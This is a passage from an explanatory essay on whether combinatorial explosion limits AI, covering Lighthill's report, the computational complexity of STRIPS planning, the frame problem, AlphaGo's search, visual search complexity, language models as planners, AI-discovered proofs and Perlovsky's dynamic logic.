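John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, responded separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He says that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. He concedes that some of them had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for theorem proving. He also disputes Lighthill's account of chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged a position, so choosing what to search mattered more than the scoring formula. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that programs would play much better by 1978.

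According to the overview in the archived edition of Lighthill's report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in British AI among academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a meeting in September 1982.

Lighthill was right that search without knowledge fails on large problems. He also reported a general opinion that nobody in the 20th century would build a highly general system that learns from a large store of knowledge, and nobody did. But he overestimated how long programs would need human heuristics. In 1972 he wrote that researchers did not consider learning programs applicable to chess. Programs that learn their own heuristics now play chess far better than any person.

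### How hard is planning in general?

Neither side in 1973 could say exactly how hard general planning is. The difficulty depends on the language used to describe the planning problems. The standard language is STRIPS, which researchers at SRI developed for Shakey. Like the cup-fetching robot's program, it lists facts and the conditions and effects of each action. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

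PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. It contains all of NP. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

Planning can be harder than the problems in NP because a plan may be too long to write down, let alone check. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 64 discs take about 18 billion billion moves.

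A planner can still find out whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. With 40 facts there are 2⁴⁰ situations, or about a trillion, and a plan that never returns to the same situation has fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. The planner checks whether some halfway situation can be reached from the start within 2³⁹ steps and can lead to the goal within another 2³⁹. It tries every situation as the halfway point and checks each half in the same way. After 40 halvings only single steps are left, which are easy to check. At any moment the planner stores only about one situation for each level of halving, or 40 × 40 = 1,600 true-or-false values. The search takes an enormous amount of time but little memory, which puts planning in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

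The other half of the proof shows that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE. The facts in a STRIPS problem can describe the contents of a computer's memory, and the actions can describe the steps of a program. A plan then exists exactly when the program will eventually output "yes". A fast general planner could therefore quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory. Bylander showed that planning remains this hard even if every action has at most two conditions and two effects.

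So no method solves every STRIPS problem in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes. The implications for a particular agent are much less clear. Stacking blocks is also a STRIPS problem, and it's easy. The robot that fetches a cup from the kitchen needs a six-step plan and will never face a problem constructed from a computer program. An agent can also accept a plan that is longer than necessary, ask for help, or give up.

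The theorem is about the problems, so it applies to brains as much as to symbolic machines. A brain or a trained network that quickly solved every planning problem would prove that P equals PSPACE, just as a symbolic program would. McCarthy had similarly said in his review that how a problem has to be solved depends more on the problem than on the solver, and that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If people plan well, it must be because most of the problems they meet are easy, or because they settle for less than perfect plans. A symbolic program can do the same. An insect avoids the difficulty because it never faces the general problem.

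Bylander also found an easy case. If actions never make a fact false, and no condition requires a fact to be false, finding a plan takes only polynomial time. Real actions do make facts false, but in the late 1990s planning programs began to ignore this when estimating how far a situation is from the goal. Such a program solves the simplified problem and counts the steps in the plan. The estimate can be misleading. For example, if a robot's gripper still counts as empty after picking up a cup, the robot seems able to carry ten cups at once. But the heuristic works for any STRIPS problem, and the program needs no information about cups or blocks beyond what the actions do.

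### What changed in October 2026

If P differs from NP, no method can solve PSPACE-complete or NP-hard problems in polynomial time, but this doesn't show how slow the best method has to be. For more precise claims, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Under a stronger version, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as the conditions get longer than those in 3-SAT, so no method would be much better than trying every setting of the variables.

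Researchers had been lowering c for decades. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracked the record in August 2026, listed the best method as taking about 1.307ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring less important factors, that method solves a problem with 100 variables in about seven minutes, while 2ⁿ steps would take 40 trillion years. But its running time still grows exponentially, so 200 variables would take nearly six million years.

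The algorithm that OpenAI announced on 26 October has no fixed c. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, its running time is roughly 2 to the power of

n × log log n / √(log n)

times some constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count how many settings satisfy all the conditions, which is harder than finding out whether there is one. Both companies have versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check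 every step.

Any argument that starts from the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger version has now lost its support. Fortnow gives several examples:

- Suppose someone wants the largest group of people in a network of n who all know one another. If the hypothesis were true, this would take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c.
- Suppose the group only has to have k members. Trying every possible group takes about nᵏ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better.
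- Suppose someone has the calendars of n people and wants to find two who have no appointments on the same day. The stronger hypothesis implied that comparing every pair, which takes about n² steps, was close to the best possible method for long enough calendars.

These conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, since a false assumption can have true consequences, but anyone who wants to rely on them needs another reason to believe them.

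The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness or PSPACE-completeness results. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate every problem in NP into it, and those translations are still valid. The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't run in polynomial time, so they don't settle whether P equals NP.

The new algorithms don't make planning faster either. Fortnow explains that they don't help with the travelling salesman problem because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The usual translation of planning also creates too many, because it needs a separate copy of every fact for every step. A problem with 40 facts and 20 steps becomes one with at least 800 variables, and the small saving in the exponent can't make up for that. A method that helped with every problem in NP would have to solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent eventually grows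 more slowly than the square root of n, the cube root of n or any other root, and Fortnow says the new result doesn't come close to that.

A related assumption has fallen after almost three decades, which raises the question of how safe it is to assume that P differs from NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch, includes notes from two years earlier on why people believe that P differs from NP. One reason is that many people have looked for fast methods for NP-hard problems and failed. Gasarch is more convinced by a second reason, that a fast method for 3-SAT would immediately give a fast method for every problem in NP. He regrets that some other popular conjectures lack comparable support, such as the one that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The events of October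 showed that a long failure to find an algorithm doesn't mean there isn't one, which weakens the first reason but does little to weaken the second.

Bylander's theorem is slightly stronger evidence of intractability than an NP-hardness result would be. Because PSPACE contains NP, planning is intractable if P differs from NP, and it could be intractable even if P equals NP.

### The frame problem

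So far the planner has had a complete and correct list of what each action does, but writing such a list is itself a problem. McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), when they tried to prove by logic that one person could start a telephone conversation with another. The proof didn't work until they added a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. They named this the frame problem, which is how an agent can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

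With m facts and n actions, up to mn such statements may be necessary. A household robot with 1,000 facts and 100 actions might need 100,000, almost all of them as trivial as the one about the telephone. This is inconvenient, but the number grows only as the product of m and n, so it isn't a combinatorial explosion.

STRIPS avoids the problem with a rule that every fact stays the same unless it appears in the action's lists. The rule works well for blocks, but less well when effects have further effects. If a robot carries a tray into the parlour, the cups on the tray go with it, and so do the spoons in the cups. The programmer has to foresee these effects or write further rules that let the robot work them out.

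Logicians wanted a similar rule for richer languages, and some proposed that an agent should assume as few changes as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a counterexample in 1986. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and then fires it at a man called Fred. We expect Fred to die. But if the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived, there would be no more changes than if he died, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the outcome we expect. Raymond Reiter offered a better solution in 1991. For each fact, the programmer writes one statement that covers every way the fact can change. For example, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if the gun was already loaded and the action was neither firing nor unloading it. A thousand facts then need only a thousand statements. For agents with a fixed list of facts and actions, this largely solves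 the problem McCarthy and Hayes described.

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates with a story about three robots. The first robot needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but had not worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The second robot is designed to work out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb explodes, it has just finished proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot is designed to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of consequences to ignore, when its time runs out.

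In this form, the problem does involve a combinatorial explosion. The first robot only needed to combine two beliefs, that the bomb was on the wagon and that things on a wagon move with it. But an agent with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and any of them might imply something important. Leonid Perlovsky's argument about learning starts from a similar count. Reiter's solution doesn't help, because it gives the robot a way to calculate whether a given fact has changed, but no way to choose which facts to check.

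Jerry Fodor thought this problem showed the limits of his own language-of-thought hypothesis, although he believed the hypothesis explained much of perception and language. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argues that general reasoning is different because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. A scientist may find that a fact about plants settles a question about the stars. Whether to accept a new belief also depends on how it fits with everything else the thinker believes, for example whether it makes the whole simpler. An operation on symbols depends only on the symbols it is applied to, so Fodor didn't see how a machine could take all its beliefs into account without going through every one.

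He also pointed out that the rule "assume that most facts stay the same" depends on a sensible choice of facts. In his example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. Switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, which changes more facts than anyone could list. Nobody would give a robot the concept of a fridgeon, but in leaving it out, the programmer has decided which facts deserve attention. Brooks made the same complaint about abstraction, though he and Fodor had little else in common.

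Brooks's advice to look again isn't enough here, because a robot that looks at the wagon will see the bomb, but it also has to realize, before it pulls the wagon, that the bomb will move with it.

A better answer is to organise the agent's memory in advance. A search engine finds the pages that mention wagons without reading all the others, because it has already built an index. If thinking about the wagon automatically brings up whatever is on it, the robot never has to consider the 50 million pairs. In 2005, Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested a related idea, that many specialised processes in the brain work at the same time, each reacting only to what concerns it, so no central process has to go through everything. In their account, the most urgent result is then broadcast to all the other processes.

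Fodor could reply that an index helps only with connections its builder expected, while the fact about plants is valuable to the astronomer because nobody expected it to matter. This is a fair objection if people are good at finding such connections, but there is little evidence that they are. Scientists sometimes connect two distant subjects, but often only after years of work on a problem, and many others had the same facts and missed the connection. In everyday life, people often overlook things like the bomb on the wagon, for example when they drive off with a cup of coffee on the roof of the car.

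## How do brains and programs find good answers in spaces too large to search?

In the 20-step planning problem, knowing three intermediate situations cut the work from thousands of years to a fraction of a second, but someone had to know those situations beforehand. Much of the progress since Lighthill's report has come from programs that learn such knowledge themselves. The board game Go shows how this works, because its rules are simple and its search space is enormous.

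### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Its estimates for chess are about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which give about 3 × 10¹²³ possible games.

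AlphaGo uses two kinds of neural network to shrink the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop looking long before the end of the game. For illustration, a program that considered only five moves at each turn and looked ten moves ahead would have fewer than ten million sequences to examine, though AlphaGo doesn't limit its search this strictly.

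DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. A policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games. It came to predict the expert's next move 57 percent of the time, against 44 percent for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. It then beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
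3. A value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. When the team had used many positions from the same human games, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

During a game, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. In simplified form, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

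Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of simulations that have already tried the move. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.50 after nine tries, which gives 0.56. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and an average of 0.48 after one try, which gives 0.58, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays the same, its total falls to about 0.55 and the search returns to A. A move with a tiny probability may never get a try.

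When one of AlphaGo's simulations reaches a new position, the value network estimates the likely outcome, and a faster, cruder policy also plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update Q, the estimated value of a move, for every move that led there. After all the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often from the current position.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that people had written, and Lighthill had criticized the chess programs of his time for relying on such formulas. AlphaGo still depended on people for the rules and the first set of games it learned from, but it learned to judge positions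 by itself.

The value network predicts the result of games between imperfect players, so its outputs are only estimates. Narrowing the search too much can also weaken it. The policy network trained on human games worked better in the search than the stronger network from the second stage. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best move.

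### Computation done in advance

In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis calls training a form of "precompute". A computer does an enormous amount of work once and compresses the result into a network, which then narrows every later search. His other example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and can propose a shape for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. In about a year, DeepMind used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science.

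Such a small sample was useful because the same physics constrains how all proteins fold, and AlphaFold learned some of these constraints. Hassabis expects the same approach to work for many natural systems, because things that survive for a long time tend to have a stable structure that a network can learn.

He looks for three features in a problem: a huge space of combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn what the space is like, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Go has all three, but Kirsh's household robot has no obvious quantity to maximise when it chooses a midnight snack.

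Hassabis suspects that P and NP are different, but suggests that computation in advance allows approximate answers to some very complex questions in polynomial time. Complexity theorists have studied this kind of preparation. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if a polynomial amount of information, prepared in advance for each problem size, were enough to solve every NP problem quickly, a hierarchy of problem classes that researchers believe to be distinct would collapse to its second level. Training a program in advance is therefore unlikely to make every instance of a hard problem easy, but it helps when new problems resemble old ones, as natural proteins do.

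### Knowing what to look for

Perception also faces a combinatorial explosion, and an animal can avoid much of it by knowing what it is looking for. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) compared two versions of visual search, in which a system has to decide whether some part of an image matches a target. In the bottom-up version, the system can test whether a part matches, but it can't use knowledge of the target to choose which parts to test. Any set of pixels could then be the right one, even if the pixels are scattered across the image. An image of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, such sets.

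Tsotsos proved that this version is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. When the system can use the target to guide the search, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the display. For example, a known target of 3 by 3 pixels fits into the small image in 324 places.

*Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (Tsotsos, 1990) concludes that the brain must solve a reshaped version of the problem, because people find things easily. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (Tsotsos, 2017) describes how. If the visual system considers only connected regions, the number of candidates falls from 2ᴾ to about P¹·⁵, where P is the number of pixels, or 8,000 for the small image. Someone looking for a red cup can also ignore movement and most other features. Knowing the target adjusts the visual system before the image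 arrives, by suppressing its response to irrelevant places and features.

Such adjustment is a top-down influence, but it isn't a symbolic plan because it contains no sequence of actions, and it doesn't need language. *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior* connects Tsotsos's result with evidence that attention to a particular target changes how animals search. But Tsotsos thinks the brain needs an executive process to choose a strategy for each visual task, a view Brooks would not have accepted.

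Tsotsos writes that these savings make it "necessary to sacrifice generality". A constellation or a scattered flock of birds isn't a connected region, so the viewer may have to piece it together slowly. Combining signals from neighbouring places also mixes up objects that are close together, and the brain may need extra time for a second pass to separate them.

Kube (1991) disputed the relevance of Tsotsos's proof to brains in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-complete*. Tsotsos had based the proof on the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items is valuable enough without being too heavy. This problem can be solved efficiently in some cases, such as when all the weights are small whole numbers. Tsotsos replied that these methods need components with no counterpart in the brain, and that they would not take the same time as people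 do.

That reply makes the conclusion depend on biology as well as mathematics. The theorem also doesn't rule out bottom-up vision on ordinary images. Many image-recognition networks work from pixels to objects in a single pass, without being given a target to look for. But they have learned from training what objects look like, so they aren't solving the problem in the form that Tsotsos proved hard.

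### Do heuristics and approximations escape intractability?

A common response to such results is that minds use heuristics and settle for answers that are good enough. Van Rooij (2015) warns in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing* that this isn't enough by itself. Connectionists have criticised symbolic theories for being intractable, and supporters of Bayesian theories, which treat thinking as reasoning with probabilities, have criticised theories based on logic for the same reason. But connectionist theories, Bayesian theories and theories based on heuristics can all be intractable too once they cover more than toy problems.

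Suppose a psychologist proposes that people choose the best combination of dishes for a dinner, and finding that combination turns out to be NP-hard. If she then says they use a heuristic, she has changed her theory, and she has to explain which combinations the heuristic produces, when they are good, and whether it stays fast as the menu grows. A rule that considers the most important clue first, then the next, is quick to follow, but working out the best order for the clues may itself be intractable.

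Approximation also has limits. Suppose a museum wants a guard on at least one end of every corridor, with as few guards as possible. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, put a guard at both ends, and repeat until none is left. The corridors it picks never share an end, so any solution needs a different guard for each, and the method uses at most twice the minimum. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee using at most 1.99 times the minimum.

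The same limit follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each player picks a number from a fixed list. Each rule links two players so that one player's number determines the other's, for example "Ben's number is Ana's plus three", returning to the start of the list after the last number. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each number for one player and working out the rest. If some rules must be broken, nobody knows in advance which ones. According to the conjecture, if the list is long enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1 percent can.

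OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. Semidefinite programming is one of the main tools for a wide range of optimisation problems. It replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, solves the easier problem and converts the result back. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof means that for many of these problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than this method gives is NP-hard.

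Like NP-hardness, these limits apply to the worst case. A program may find nearly the smallest number of guards for an actual museum, and a robot can often manage with a plan twice as long as necessary. But in general planning, finding any plan can be intractable, even if a longer one would be acceptable.

Van Rooij recommends restricting the problems a theory covers. A theory that correctly describes people on the problems they can solve may also cover many they can't, which makes it too general but not necessarily wrong about how people think. For example, if the blocks problems an agent meets never have more than five deadlocks, with two ways to break each, the agent has at most 32 combinations to try, however many blocks there are.

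This remedy needs more support than a general claim that the problems people face are usually easy. Someone has to show that those problems actually have the restriction, that the restricted problem is tractable, and that people do worse on problems without it.

### Language models as planners

For several years, researchers reported that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found otherwise in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later revised to include newer models. They created 360 new tasks in eight standard domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and gave each model a formal description of the facts, actions and goal. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked their plans.

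Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since succeeded by Gemini 4, solved 245 tasks. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, the older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The team also replaced every meaningful name with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but a language model can no longer use words such as "truck" or "stack" as hints. Gemini still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. For each domain, the table shows how many of the 45 tasks Gemini solved and how many the best conventional planner for that domain solved.

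| Domain | Best planner | Gemini | Gemini, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Serving snacks | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes in a maze | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. Someone who knew which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini did.

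Remembering familiar puzzles may explain part of Gemini's success with disguised names. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, including the blocks and the box-pushing puzzle. But it never recognised the other four and lost only seven tasks there, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, the same method that lets a symbolic program avoid searching. In general, Gemini isn't guaranteed to find a plan, and a plan it finds may be wrong. It also used far more computing power than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core and are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

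Weaker models depend more on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on a small sample of 40 blocks problems. It solved 67.5 percent when facts and actions had ordinary names, and 40 percent when all those names were replaced with meaningless ones.

Debnath and colleagues also tried to predict how many steps the shortest plan would need. The old heuristic of ignoring the facts that actions make false ranked problems in three domains almost correctly, with an average correlation of 0.93. A network they designed and trained for this task reached only 0.40. So a general heuristic can still beat a learned one, at least on these problems, which needed at most 12 steps.

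A language model can also write a planning program and leave the individual problems to it. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), programs written this way solved 563 problems, compared with 557 for the conventional planner LAMA. The programs did very badly in domains that the model had not understood. Still, these models do create their own heuristics, and Sutherland had told Lighthill in 1973 that there was no solution in sight for making a program do that.

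All these tests begin with a complete and correct list of facts and actions. People had already decided what mattered, as the programmers did when they described the monkey and the bananas, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can plan in a kitchen that nobody has described for it.

### Searching for a proof

Mathematicians also search among combinations. A formal proof of 1,000 symbols, each drawn from a set of 100, is one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and many real proofs are far longer. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general. An AI thus found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a space too large to search exhaustively.

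Aaronson quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She writes that the AI's approach relies on a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. A code in this sense is a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. This one differs from the two earlier codes she named, so the model had not just repeated a known proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

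Even a tiny improvement can show where to look for a larger one. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an OpenAI model refuted this conjecture in May 2026. Its construction, which came from algebraic number theory, gave about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε was around 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

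A reliable checker makes such searches much easier, because a model can make many wrong attempts and the checker can still identify a correct one. But someone has to give the checker the right statement to check. OpenAI submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish this. The paper's expert committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Everyday plans rarely have a checker, since a robot often can't find out whether a plan works without carrying it out.

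### Are these systems symbolic agents?

AlphaGo is partly symbolic. Like early AI programs, it represents the board exactly, applies the rules of the game and searches a tree of possible moves. But it identifies promising moves with neural networks, which encode how to do this in millions of numbers rather than in rules that someone wrote. AlphaFold isn't a symbolic planner, because it doesn't search for a sequence of actions.

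Language models are harder to classify. They read and write discrete symbols, and the strongest can handle new names almost as well as familiar ones, which is evidence that they can recombine what they know. They also write out intermediate steps in words before they answer. But inside the network, patterns of numbers determine each next word, and there is no separate list of facts or fixed set of inference rules. There is a good case that language models use concepts by Kirsh's standard, which requires only that a system can recombine its knowledge, but they aren't symbolic agents by the older standard, which requires a knowledge base with an inference engine.

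The explosion argument has a problem whether or not Gemini is a symbolic agent. If it is, then a symbolic agent can plan in eight quite different domains without searching through all the combinations, which contradicts the third premise. If it isn't, the argument doesn't apply to it, and a sceptic has to show that learning also runs into an explosion.

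## Has complexity theory shown that a general mind cannot be learned?

Sceptics have two developed arguments that combinatorial explosion is also a problem for machines that learn. Leonid Perlovsky, who studied pattern recognition at Harvard and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, held that rule-based programs and neural networks run into the same explosion because both rely on logic, and that brains avoid it by working differently. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they say they have proved that nobody can learn a human-like mind from examples of human behaviour in a realistic amount of time.

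### Perlovsky's case against logic

*Learning in brain and machine* (Perlovsky, 2013) begins with an object that always looks the same. A program can store one picture of it and compare new pictures pixel by pixel, so the work grows only with the number of pixels. But real objects look different from different angles and distances, and they appear among other objects that vary too. Suppose a kitchen contains ten objects, each of which can look 100 different ways. A program that learns the objects separately needs 1,000 examples, but one that has to see every possible scene needs 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

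*Brain. Conscious and Unconscious Mechanisms of Cognition, Emotions, and Language* (2012), a review that presents the same theory, describes three attempts to escape this problem. In the 1960s, researchers hoped that programs would learn everything from examples, but these often had to include combinations of objects as well as single objects. In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested giving programs ready-made rules, since most scientists learn Newton's laws from books rather than discovering them as Newton did. Exceptions then required more rules, and programmers had to consider combinations of rules. In the 1980s, programs used adjustable models of objects. They had to assign each part of the data to a model, and the number of possible assignments exploded.

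The review attributes all three failures to logic. A rule is a logical statement, and so is a training example such as "this is a chair". A program that treats every variation as a separate statement has to go through all their combinations. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, but according to the review it doesn't help, because the program still has to find the right degree of fuzziness for every model at every step.

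Perlovsky says that 100 pixels have 100¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is correct if each pixel can take 100 values, but he is wrong that there are about as many sequences of 300 zeros and ones. There are 2³⁰⁰ such sequences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, whereas 100¹⁰⁰ is 10²⁰⁰. The mistake hardly affects his argument, since no computer could go through 10⁹⁰ sequences either. A more serious weakness is that he treats the number of combinations as the amount of work required, although a program that stacks blocks can ignore nearly all the possible arrangements.

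He also connects the explosion with Gödel's theorem. He concedes that Gödel's proof of unprovable statements would not apply to a finite system such as a brain or a computer, and suggests that such a system faces an unmanageable number of statements instead. This is only an analogy, because a Gödel sentence has no proof in its system, whereas a problem with too many combinations has an answer that a computer would find with enough time. The review also says that Gödel proved the "internal inconsistency of formal logic". Gödel proved that a consistent system of the relevant kind leaves some sentences unprovable, which doesn't make logic inconsistent. Perlovsky also relies on Lucas and Penrose's argument that the mind is not a formal system, which has the weaknesses already described.

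### From vague to crisp

Perlovsky's alternative, which he calls dynamic logic, matches bottom-up signals from the senses with top-down models, which are the mind's expectations of what it might perceive. The models start out vague, so each fits almost every signal a little, and they gradually become precise.

Suppose a camera that sees along a single line detects spots of light at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10. Two lamps, A and B, produced them, but the program doesn't know where the lamps are or which spots belong to which lamp. It starts with a guess that A is at 4 and B is at 6. A bell-shaped curve around each lamp measures how well a spot fits it, and both curves are so wide at first that they cover most of the line. The program then repeats three steps:

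1. It divides each spot between the lamps in proportion to how well the spot fits each one.
2. It moves each lamp to the average position of the spots, weighted by the lamp's share of each spot.
3. It makes the curves narrower.

If the curves have a standard deviation of 3, then 2, then 1, the numbers develop as follows:

| Round | Width of curves | A | B | A's share of the spot at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
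| 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 9.4 | nearly 100% |
| Result | | 0.5 | 9.5 | |

The program has nothing like the logical statement "this spot came from A" until the end, when each spot belongs almost entirely to one lamp.

In general, the share of signal n that belongs to model m is

f(m|n) = r(m) ℓ(n|m) / Σ r(k) ℓ(n|k)

where ℓ(n|m) measures how well the signal fits the model, r(m) is the weight of the model, and the sum runs over all models k. *Physics of the Mind*, a later account of the theory, compares these shares to the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives after someone has seen the evidence.

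Four spots can be divided between two lamps in 16 ways, but the program calculates only eight shares in each round instead of examining every division. It can do this because the overall fit is a product of sums, one for each spot. Multiplying out (a + b)(c + d)(e + f) gives eight terms, but three additions and two multiplications give the same result. The saving grows rapidly with the number of spots.

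In the 2012 review, a program using dynamic logic looks for "smile" and "frown" shapes in an image of 100 by 100 points. People cannot see the shapes because the noise is two to four times as strong. The program starts with one large blob, switches to three, and eventually replaces the blobs with curves. There are 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 10,000 points to five models, or about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ (the review gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰). Instead of checking them all, the program needed 22 rounds and about a billion operations.

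This is an impressive reduction, but people had told the program to look for blobs and parabolas. According to the review, it would probably have failed if the noise had been ten times as strong. The method also closely resembles expectation maximisation, a standard statistical technique from 1977, which improves the fit in every round but may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Starting with wide curves makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

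Dynamic logic also undermines Perlovsky's diagnosis. It runs on an ordinary computer, and Perlovsky accepts that the computer's operations are logical, though he says they are at a different level from human thinking. So logic itself can't cause the explosion. The explosion comes from considering every combination separately, which a program can avoid in many ways. An ordinary neural network also learns gradually. Before training, it may give "chair", "table" and "dog" similar probabilities for the same picture, and thousands of small adjustments then make its answers more definite.

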